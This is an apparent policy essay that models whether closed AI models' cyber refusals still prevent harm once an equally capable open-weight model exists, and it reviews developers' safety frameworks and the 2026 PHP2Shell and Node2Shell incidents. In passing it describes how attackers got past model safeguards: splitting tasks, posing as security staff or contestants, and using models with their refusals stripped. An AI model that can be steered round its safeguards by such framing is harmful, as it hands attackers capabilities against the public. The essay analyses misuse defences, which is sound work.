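Even so, refusals achieve little in the long run without hardening. If nobody hardened anything and every attacker switched to the open-weight model in month five, refusals would avert 4.5 units of harm, after which harm would continue at full strength. Over ten years, refusals would avert less than 4% of the total.

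### Whether refused attackers come back

That calculation also assumes that an attacker who meets a refusal gives up for good. Suppose instead that he waits for the open-weight model and tries again in month five, and that nobody stays with closed models. Without hardening, refusals would then postpone harm but not prevent any.

With slow hardening, refusals avert 0.7 units of harm, because some of the postponed attacks no longer work by month five. With fast hardening, they avert 1.3. (If the attackers had given up, the figures would be 3.7 and 2.2.) In this case, faster hardening nearly doubles the value of refusals, so the layers are complements, as the argument for an adaptation buffer requires. They stop being complements only if *T* is below about 2.8 months, because hardening is then so fast that little harm remains for refusals to avert.

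How useful refusals are without hardening therefore depends on how many attackers give up after being refused. A bored teenager who asks a chatbot for ransomware may not try again, so refusing him helps even if nobody hardens anything. A ransomware gang will try again, so refusals help against it only to the extent that defenders harden their systems in the meantime.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build their whole estimate of risk around attackers' patience. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set limit. Theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 to spend who devote more than two weeks to an attack. They write the annual risk as

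*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend.

A developer using this method first pays a red team to get past its safeguards and records how long each harmful request takes. It then adds that time to the attacker's schedule. An attack that would have taken three months might now take five. Anyone willing to spend only four would then fail, so the developer lowers its estimate of the attack's chance of success.

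Clymer and colleagues note that hardening fits into the same equation, because it lowers either *D* or *p*. They do not ask whether the layers are complements, but their equation implies that they are again substitutes. *D* multiplies everything else, so hardening that halves the damage from a success also halves the harm that safeguards avert.

Refusals and hardening can raise each other's value when both delay the attacker. Suppose an attack takes two months, refusals add three more, and DNA screening adds another three while he looks for a careless supplier. If he is willing to spend seven months, he has enough time to get past either obstacle alone, but not both. If many attackers would give up at about the same point, the two delays can prevent far more attacks together than separately.

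Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attackers need time to finish their projects. A developer that responds within a month can repair the safeguards or, at worst, restrict access to the model. The release of an equally capable open-weight model is like a universal jailbreak that nobody can repair. For slow projects such as a biological weapon, though, the simulation suggests that defenders would have somewhat longer than *L* before the danger peaked.

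They would have no such grace period against fast attacks. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm, and GLM-5.3's quickest attack on Firefox took only 12 hours. Clymer and colleagues also admit that some of their assumptions are false, such as the assumption that attempts are independent of one another, though a developer can make these assumptions conservative.

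### Complacency and early access

In both calculations, defenders harden at the same speed whether or not AI models refuse. In practice, refusals and access controls could change *T* in either direction.

Visible safeguards might make people complacent. A hospital manager who reads that chatbots refuse to write malware may put off replacing an old system. With *T* at 12 months and the original inputs, refusals reduce the harm from 12 units to 6.9. If complacency then raised *T* to about 18.5 months, the harm would return to 12 units, the same as without refusals.

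Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. Organisations were slow to install patches long before chatbots began refusing requests, so slow patching now is not evidence of it. Some relaxation would be reasonable if the layers are substitutes, because a hospital that faces fewer attacks has less reason to spend money on stopping them. But expecting the protection to last would be a mistake, because a closed model's safeguards may lose much of their effect within five months, while a hospital that skips an upgrade may keep the old system for years.

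Toner evidently worried that readers would find the idea of a buffer too comforting, because she ends by insisting that using one well takes several ambitious projects and "a real sense of urgency". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that developers are distributing AI models that beat PhD-level experts on some tests of skills useful for biochemical misuse, and that people can consistently get round these models' safeguards.

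Developers can become complacent too. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a release is too risky when the exposure it creates exceeds what society's resilience can absorb, so the same AI model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable later. The rule is sensible, but it gives a developer with a commercial interest in publishing a reason to overestimate how well society has prepared, and nobody can recall the weights if that estimate is wrong.

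Early access, by contrast, is the strongest reason to think the layers are complements. Ingham and colleagues found that mitigation and adaptation can be complements in one special case, where the amount of mitigation affects the cost of adapting. Vetted access can create a similar link, because it gives defenders a tool that makes hardening cheaper, and they get it before most attackers do. If a programme like Glasswing cut *T* from 12 months to nine, refusals and the programme together would avert 7.4 units, compared with 5.1 for refusals alone.

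The restrictions would be only part of the reason for this. A developer could release its AI model to everyone and still pay for scans of important software. Hardening might then go just as fast, but attackers would have the same tool from the first day. Restrictions that also kept defenders from using the model would make *T* longer.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why defenders' advantage might return with each new generation of AI models. Efficiency gains make an existing capability cheaper to reproduce (the "access effect"), but they also improve the performance available for a given budget (the "performance effect"). In the paper's example, a large developer is the first to reach a dangerous capability X, followed by a medium-sized company and eventually an individual. By then the large developer has a much stronger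 model, which it can use to find software flaws before people with capability X exploit them.

Pilz and colleagues' "critical period", which is much like Toner's buffer, is the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. Their basic account assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. They recognise that publishing weights ends the critical period immediately, and they advise developers to give weights only to responsible researchers.

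The leaders' advantage also has limits. It shrinks on tasks where AI models approach a performance ceiling, although a rich developer can still run more copies than an attacker can. Defenders may need legal permission to let an AI system act inside a sensitive network or read private messages. In some fields, attack may be easier than defence whatever AI the defenders use. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

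Software should be among the easier fields to defend, because a patch removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. But having a better AI model does not guarantee that defenders find a flaw first, as GLM-5.3's discovery of one in Firefox showed.

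## What refusals are worth once an equal open-weight model exists

An open-weight model reaches parity when it matches a closed model on the capability an attacker needs. After that, the closed model's refusals can stop only the people who keep using it. In the calculation with time, parity on the first day means setting *L* to zero, and the harm that refusals avert falls to

*V* = *rsT*.

With the earlier inputs (*r* = 0.9, *s* = 0.2, *T* = 12 months), refusals then prevent 2.2 of 12 units of harm, compared with 5.1 when the open-weight model arrives after five months. Refusals lose more than half their value, but they retain some as long as some attackers keep using closed models.

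At parity, a smaller delay to defenders is also enough to cancel the benefit of refusals. Total harm is then *T*(1 − *rs*), so if refusals slow hardening, harm rises in proportion to *T*. Refusals reduce harm only if *T* stays below 12/(1 − 0.18), or about 14.6 months, compared with about 18.5 months with a five-month lag.

Both results depend heavily on *s*, the share of attackers who stay, and 0.2 was an invented figure.

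| Share who stay (*s*) | Harm averted, five-month lag | Harm averted at parity | Longest *T* at which refusals still help at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 12.6 months |
| 0.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 14.6 months |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 21.8 months |

If only one attacker in 20 stays, slowing defenders by two and a half weeks is enough to make refusals useless.

Defenders can leave closed models too. Cisco Talos suggests that security teams use a closed model for most work and automatically pass refused requests to a smaller model they control. They can also rent computing power from a host that adds no refusals of its own. Neither is easy, because graphics processors can take months to arrive, few teams have the specialists to run them, and unfiltered capacity is often scarce.

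Attackers face some of the same obstacles as defenders, so *s* and the delay to defenders probably rise and fall together. Where open-weight models are easy to run, refusals stop few attackers but also delay few defenders. The match isn't exact, though. Saxe worries about Chinese-controlled models executing commands on the servers that democracies depend on, and a bank may forbid them for that reason, but that concern wouldn't deter a criminal.

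### Attackers who stay with closed models

In the calculation, an attacker counts as staying only if he gives up after the closed model refuses him. Someone who switches to GLM-5.3 after a refusal has lost very little. So *s* is the share of attackers who start with a closed model multiplied by the fraction of those who quit after a refusal. If half start there and two in five of them quit, *s* is 0.2.

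AI companies' misuse reports give some idea of the first share. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese government. Saxe's summary of reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft lists reconnaissance, phishing, translation and coding help among attackers' uses of AI. The reports count somewhat against his view that attackers will not rely heavily on closed models, since the companies could write them only because attackers had used their models.

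Such reports cannot give a percentage, however, because a company sees only its own users, not the people who run open-weight models in private. The 2025 cases also come from a time when open-weight models were clearly worse at hacking, which gave attackers a reason to stay with company-run models. They lose that reason once an open-weight model is equally good.

There is less evidence on how many attackers give up after a refusal. Google reported in November 2025 that one attacker, after its Gemini model refused him, posed as a contestant in a hacking competition and got the help he wanted. It also described malware used against Ukraine that sent its requests to an open-weight Qwen model. Cisco Talos writes that state-backed groups moved to models on their own machines after developers banned them. It offers no evidence, but the claim is plausible for groups with staff and money. Nobody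 seems to have measured how often less capable attackers do the same.

Cost gives attackers little reason to stay with a closed model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Lack of skill probably keeps fewer attackers there than one might expect, because renting an open-weight model from a hosting company requires an account and a means of payment but no hardware. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require hosting companies, among others, to secure the systems they control. If such rules came to include checks on customers, more attackers would face some kind of control even when open-weight models are as capable as closed ones.

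Once an equal open-weight model exists, refusals can still stop people who find it inconvenient to switch. People who ask their usual chatbot for malware on a whim may make up a large share of the attempts but a much smaller share of the harm, and the value of refusals depends on the harm they prevent. Suppose 90 novices would each do one unit of damage and 10 experts would each do 20. If half the novices stay with closed models and all the experts leave, the people who stay are 45% of the attackers but account for only 16% of the damage.

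For serious hacking, *s* is therefore probably below 0.2, though the evidence can't rule out a higher figure. Whatever value remains here comes from refusals themselves rather than monitoring, because a person who makes one careless request and gives up never produces the pattern of behaviour that monitoring depends on.

### Attackers whom monitoring reveals

The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 got past Claude's refusals by splitting its work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm. Anthropic still detected the activity through monitoring, then closed the accounts and warned the targets.

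Once an equal open-weight model exists, refusals and monitoring can work against each other. A strict refusal or a quick ban may send a capable attacker to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. If the developer lets the attacker continue in order to study their methods, its own model does part of the attacker's work.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra vary by user. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that seem to carry a higher risk. OpenAI also examines more of those users' activity together, to catch misuse that no single conversation reveals. This seems sensible, because monitoring identifies the suspicious accounts, refusals limit what those accounts can do, and most other users are spared the stricter rules. But these safeguards have no effect on attackers who have already switched to an equally capable open-weight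 model.

Saxe's proposal to keep monitoring and drop most restrictions is strongest when an equal open-weight model exists. A developer can watch for abuse, ban accounts and alert victims without refusing every borderline request. Dropping most restrictions would remove the protection against casual attackers, but that protection is small if *s* is small.

### Capabilities that open-weight models still lack

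A model can reach parity on one capability and still lag on another. Axios reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but trailed both at developing exploits. *L* was therefore about zero for finding flaws but still positive for developing exploits.

Refusals should differ by capability if open-weight models match some capabilities sooner than others. Suppose that finding flaws and building exploits each lead to one unit of harm a month, and that open-weight models have reached parity at finding flaws but will take five months to reach it at building exploits. Refusals avert 2.2 units of harm from finding flaws and 5.1 from building exploits. If the developer stops refusing to find flaws, the 2.2 units are no longer averted, but defenders can work faster. Total harm falls if this shortens *T* for both capabilities from 12 months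 to less than about 10.8, so a gain of little more than a month is enough to justify the change.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer fuzzers as a precedent for letting everyone search for software flaws. Fuzzers feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and for years they have found flaws on a scale that people cannot match. Anyone could download them, and they became a standard tool of defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. This precedent is fairly good evidence about finding flaws but weaker evidence about exploits, because a fuzzer typically produces a crash, and it still took an expert to turn a crash into an attack.

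Closed models can also gain new capabilities while open-weight models are catching up with their old ones. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the benchmark's flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it attacked a hardened browser, broke out of the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. By comparison, GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox could read files and send them to the attacker.

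Refusals are as useful against attacks like these as they were before an equal open-weight model existed. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Access controls also help, and OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announces similar safeguards in a new area, against finding new or better ways to break widely used encryption.

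A developer can keep much of the benefit of refusals by shifting them to newer capabilities in this way, as long as its models stay ahead of open-weight ones. The protection on any one capability still ends when open-weight models catch up.

### Limits on copying

Refusals on a closed model might also delay the next open-weight model by making distillation harder. The security company Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If GPT-5.5 was a source, Z.ai worked quickly, since GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2. Distillation evidently concerns OpenAI, whose *Security* news page carries a notice dated 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

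Refusals only partly prevent competitors from copying a model, because they do not stop them from copying its ordinary programming skill. Detecting and closing the accounts used for copying probably matters more. Preventing copying also comes too late for any capability that open-weight models already match. For the next capability, if open-weight models took six months to catch up instead of five, refusals would avert about 5.6 units of harm instead of 5.1.

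### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. It is the difference

*R*(with the model) − *R*(without it),

where *R* is the risk to society as a whole. Suppose someone jailbreaks a closed model to get an exploit that GLM-5.3 would have written for him the same day. The attack counts towards the closed model's absolute risk but adds nothing to its marginal risk. At parity, a world in which closed models drop their refusals has 2.2 more units of harm than one in which they keep them, so the marginal risk of dropping them is smaller than before but not zero.

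How much a refusal reduces risk depends on which tools count as already available. If that baseline is updated to include every earlier release, small increases in risk can add up to a large danger that no single release appears to cause. For example, if ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last, each would look nearly harmless, though together they raise it by ten points.

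Some companies use a fixed baseline to avoid this. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A strong open-weight model released in 2026 does not change either threshold, though it can change what the companies do about a model that has crossed one.

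### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI's framework has the most explicit clause, under which OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one area, such as cybersecurity, if another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it opens new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

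Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It promises to share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

Another passage in the framework, which could matter just as much, lists "baseline risk from other deployments" among the criteria OpenAI's safety advisory group normally uses to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. That passage does not repeat those conditions, so a rival's model could apparently influence a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered anything. The wording may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI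 began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser rule. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the framework says, the marginal risk of Google's own release "is likely low". Other factors include how well Google's safeguards work and how often related harm has occurred. The passage does not require Google to announce that it has relied on this comparison or to stay safer than its rivals. Similarly, Google may treat its protection of weights from theft as adequate if it matches that of comparable models.

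Anthropic's rule is mainly about whether to go ahead with a model. Until February 2026, its policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lets the company argue that its models add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose.

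If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on this argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what good comes from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. These procedural checks are stronger than OpenAI's or Google's, but the policy does not generally require Anthropic to stay safer than the competitor it cites. Anthropic promises to hold a model back until its precautions match its rivals' only if the model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and those rivals have strong safeguards. Otherwise, when a competitor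 has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it but not necessarily a delay.

GLM-5.3 may well have met the conditions in OpenAI's clause. It rivalled Mythos Preview at building exploits, simple techniques usually got past its safeguards, and OpenAI had treated some of its own models as High in cybersecurity since February. But OpenAI did not invoke the clause in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, days after Z.ai released the weights, and described stronger safeguards instead. Anthropic also became more cautious, pausing the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

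Neither decision really tests the clauses, because both companies' models were more advanced than any open-weight model available at the time. A better test would be whether the companies relax the safeguards on an older closed model that GLM-5.3 fully matches.

### Whether every company can cite the others

The case for such clauses starts from the fact that total risk depends on every developer. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company may decide a model's weights are too dangerous to publish, and another can publish those of an equivalent model after very little testing. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, identifies this collective action problem as the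 company's main justification for changing its policy.

Refusals also burden legitimate users every day, so a company that keeps them after they have stopped preventing harm makes its product worse for no benefit. Some of those users may move to a model with no safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. The danger is that companies will cite one another to justify weaker safeguards. If one lowers its safeguards because of a rival, a third can cite both, and each can describe its own contribution to the risk as small.

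How serious this is depends on how attackers behave. Suppose three closed models are as capable as the open-weight one, and the 20% of attackers who stay with closed models are split evenly between them. If these attackers never switch models, a company that drops its refusals adds about 0.7 units of harm whatever the other two do, so it can't justify the decision by pointing to a rival that has already dropped its own. If these attackers would all move to any closed model that complied, the first company to drop its refusals would add the full 2.2 units. The other two could then drop theirs and truthfully report a marginal risk of zero.

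At parity the first case seems closer to the truth. Someone willing to shop around for a model without refusals has probably found the open-weight one already. The attackers whom refusals still stop mostly do not look for alternatives, so a rival's weak safeguards make little difference to them. Companies therefore have good reason to be more reluctant to use these clauses than the idea of marginal risk first suggests. The objection keeps some force, however, because some people would try a second chatbot but never an open-weight model.

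OpenAI tries to avoid "a race to the bottom" by requiring itself to remain more protective than the other developer. Two companies that both followed this rule couldn't take turns undercutting each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But they could both cite the same careless third company and settle just above its level of protection. If that company's model is open-weight and anyone can strip its safeguards, almost any protection would satisfy the rule. The effective limit would then be the requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement.

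Whether the rival model is open-weight or closed also matters. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its capabilities are a permanent part of the baseline. A closed competitor can repair weak safeguards within weeks, so a company that lowers its own in response may make a temporary problem permanent. Clauses limited to open-weight models would be easier to defend, but neither OpenAI's nor Google's makes this distinction.

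People also disagree about whether conditional promises are worth much. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky's personal defence of Anthropic's new policy, points out that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had meant a conditional one.

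The commenter has the stronger argument on a plain reading, since a right to rewrite a promise later is different from a condition stated in advance. But a stated condition is probably better policy than an absolute promise that a company abandons under pressure. Outsiders can check whether the rival model exists and how well its safeguards work, but it is much harder for them to check the company's judgement that overall risk has not increased.

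### Why biology is different

Parity is a stronger reason to relax cyber refusals than biological ones. At parity, refusals avert *rsT* units of harm, so they are worth more where hardening is slower. They avert 2.2 units if *T* is 12 months, and would avert 6.5 if *T* were three years, which is not extreme for vaccine factories or ventilation. Each unit of harm could also be far larger in biology.

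Refusals also slow biological defences less than software defences. Software defenders use AI models to find flaws, write patches and investigate break-ins, so a refusal delays hardening directly. A refusal to explain how to modify a virus may annoy a vaccine researcher, but it does not delay a law on DNA screening or a factory that makes respirators. *T* is therefore less likely to reach the point where refusals do more harm than good.

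Kapoor and Narayanan think the same general approach works for both. They argue that if restrictions can gain only a few months, investing in resilience is urgent. In biology, that means working on the steps after someone has the information, which require materials, equipment and practical skill. They are right that governments should start on this now, and they accept that restrictions may help in the short run. But they blame slow government for the past neglect of resilience, and that slowness is also a reason to keep refusals in biology until the other defences exist.

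The developers' rules partly reflect this difference. OpenAI's framework warns that a new biological threat could kill millions of people with "few available societal safeguards" in place. Its listed responses to Critical biological capability include contributing to pandemic preparedness and halting development until adequate safeguards exist. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release applies to one area at a time, so a careless cyber release would not allow it to weaken those for biology.

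Anthropic goes further on biology. Its policy commits it to maintain or improve its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons, which include classifiers and exemptions for trusted users, and it expects to do so regardless of what competitors do. The policy's table of thresholds has no equivalent entry for cyberattacks, so the company is freer to adjust its hacking safeguards as open-weight models improve.

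The share of attackers who stay with a model that refuses them might be lower in biology than in hacking, which somewhat weakens the case for refusals. A person prepared to spend months in a laboratory can easily spend a day setting up an open-weight model. Refusals would then stop impulsive people who were unlikely to succeed anyway, and DNA suppliers would have to stop the others.

But parity in biology is also easier to prevent, because developers can filter dangerous biological information out of their training data. If the leading open-weight developers did this, *L* for biology would stay above zero after it had reached zero for hacking, and closed models' refusals of dangerous biology requests would keep more of their value.

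## What happened after GLM-5.3 was released

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, so anyone could download a model that builds exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which lets people modify it and use it for almost any purpose. It is about a ninth the size of Kimi K3, so it is much easier to run. The 14 weeks between its release and early December are the first chance to see what happens when an open-weight model reaches parity in a dangerous capability.

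AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did better on Irregular's long attack scenarios than any earlier open-weight model, but still trailed the leading closed models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would presumably frustrate criminals as well as other users.

### The predictions

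In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reviewed in October what people had said about Mythos in April. He quotes Anthropic's warning that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it "would be chaos", with attackers gaining access to undisclosed flaws in essentially all the world's software.

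In late April, Chmura made a more modest forecast that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months, which would raise the risk of large-scale disruption. After GLM-5.2 came out in June, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that AI agents running on criminals' own machines could transform their business. He imagined one person managing a team of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in.

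Lambert had been sceptical of fears about open models from the start, though his April article in Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, conceded that Mythos was a more nuanced case than earlier scares because the danger to computer systems was less hypothetical. In early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos had accidentally become open-weight in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that the result would have looked like a faster version of existing trends. He added that people who feared open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

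Their predictions are harder to falsify than he suggests. Anthropic did not specify a date or an amount of damage. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were talking about criminals getting Mythos in April, which did not happen. Chmura's forecast is the easiest to check, but even if it came true, it would be compatible with Lambert's view.

### PHP2Shell

About two weeks after Lambert made his claim, two flaws known as PHP2Shell caused the internet's worst scare of the year. They were in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws had been there for more than a decade. Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. Ferreira (2026) also reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that PHP's small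 team of maintainers already knew about the problem.

In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits for flaws in PHP, and reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that audits using closed models from OpenAI and Google found the flaws. PHP2Shell therefore began as an example of defenders using these models to find flaws before criminals did.

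The plan was to keep the details of PHP2Shell secret until a patch was ready, but someone leaked them, and a fix that should have been routine was rushed (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop*, 2026). PHP released emergency patches on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to build exploits before website owners could install the patches. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026), and banks in Japan went offline.

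The first day was calmer than many had feared. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, found the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected.

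By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no sign of mass exploitation. On the same day, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that PHP was not issuing an emergency patch for a further flaw that could let an attacker run code on a server. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries. They had turned 24 firewalls into backdoors and got into a network linked to the US government.

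The total may have grown since, because Ferreira's headline in early November was that the exploit was ravaging servers. Whittaker judged on 30 October that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. In December, Irei was still asking whether the episode had been an emergency or mass hysteria.

Damage may have been low both because the flaws were hard to exploit and because website owners patched or closed their sites in time. The BSI's finding supports the first explanation, but a difficult exploit also gives owners more time to patch, so the two are hard to separate. The shutdowns also caused harm, since a customer who can't reach their bank is worse off whether or not anyone was about to attack it.

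### Node2Shell

On the day PHP released its patches, the maintainers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, disclosed another serious flaw, Node2Shell. The flaw was in Brotli, a Google library for compressing data. An attacker who gets a program to decompress specially made data can corrupt the program's memory and may be able to take control of the program. *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026) lists other software that uses Brotli and may be at risk, including Microsoft's .NET and the video tool FFmpeg. Three older versions of Node.js are also vulnerable and will never get a fix.

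A developer added the repair to Brotli's open-source code on 27 February, but nobody released a new version or warned users for nearly eight months, which is an extreme patch gap. For roughly the last eight weeks of that gap, anyone could have given the repair to GLM-5.3 and asked for an exploit, as Epoch AI did with Firefox.

There is no sign that anyone did. After the disclosure, people published demonstration exploits on GitHub. The security company ELLIO then recorded attacks that used the public exploit. The attacks came from an internet address that had also sent PHP2Shell exploits and probed other companies' remote-access products. This looks like criminals' usual habit of trying every new exploit on as many machines as possible, and copying a published exploit doesn't require AI. However, a careful attacker could have used the flaw before October without leaving much evidence.

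Lambert writes that people began to call the month "Black October" because of these and other critical disclosures, including one about GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. He also mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency responders were under strain, and takes the strain as a sign that the system was working. That seems a little generous, since stretched responders have less time for the next flaw.

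### What open-weight models contributed

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a major attack to GLM-5.3 by early December. The table sorts the main cases by what is known about the AI involved.

| Case | Role of AI | Evidence of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of PHP2Shell | Researchers used OpenAI and Google models | None known |
| PHP2Shell attacks | Unknown | None known |
| Node2Shell attacks | None needed, because attackers had a public exploit | None known |
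| Ransomware attack on British schools | A model seems to have rewritten failed commands | Investigators could not identify the model |
| Firefox exploits | GLM-5.3 built them | Certain, but in Epoch AI's experiment |

The attack on the schools shows why attribution is difficult. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes how a criminal using the 3AM ransomware broke into one British school's network in September and then connected it to other schools' networks. On 13 September the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. He changed one part of it after another 49 seconds, and 47 seconds after that he had rewritten the whole command for a different tool. A person would probably have needed longer for the rewrite than for the small change. But the attacker took minutes to move from one task to the next, which suggests that a human chose the tasks and a model dealt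 with the errors.

Baciu's company, Bitdefender, could not examine the attacker's computer, so it does not know which model he used, whether the model ran locally, or whether he was copying text back and forth. Even if the model was open-weight, the case would be weak evidence about parity, because the attacker relied mostly on standard Windows tools and well-known hacking programs and could probably have managed with a much weaker model than GLM-5.3.

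This difficulty makes open-weight models look safer than they are. Only the developers of closed models can see and report misuse, so even if criminals used both kinds equally, most publicly reported cases would involve closed models.

Some of the autumn's damage was also ordinary crime. A major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance became public at the end of October, but Lambert points out that thieves were robbing such companies long before they had capable AI models.

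The best baseline is from June, shortly after GLM-5.2 came out. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. But he thought that many of the AI-written exploits used in real attacks were not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. GLM-5.3 reduces the skill needed to write an exploit, but attackers still have to choose victims, get the exploit to them and turn access into money.

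Criminals can also rent models without safeguards. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast that Lambert recorded with his colleague Florian Brand, links to two companies that sell access to "abliterated" models, meaning models with their refusals removed. One offers a version of DeepSeek.

### Lambert's second thoughts

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, and said he should have defined it. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He thought that people who already expected such difficulties from AI could call this fine, but that the word understated it for everyone else. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

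He kept his main argument that a flaw has to pass through several stages before it hurts anyone. For example, a criminal using Epoch's Firefox attack would still have to get people to visit a web page set up for it. He also distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder, which had happened on the evidence up to the end of October, and public infrastructure failing, which mostly hadn't.

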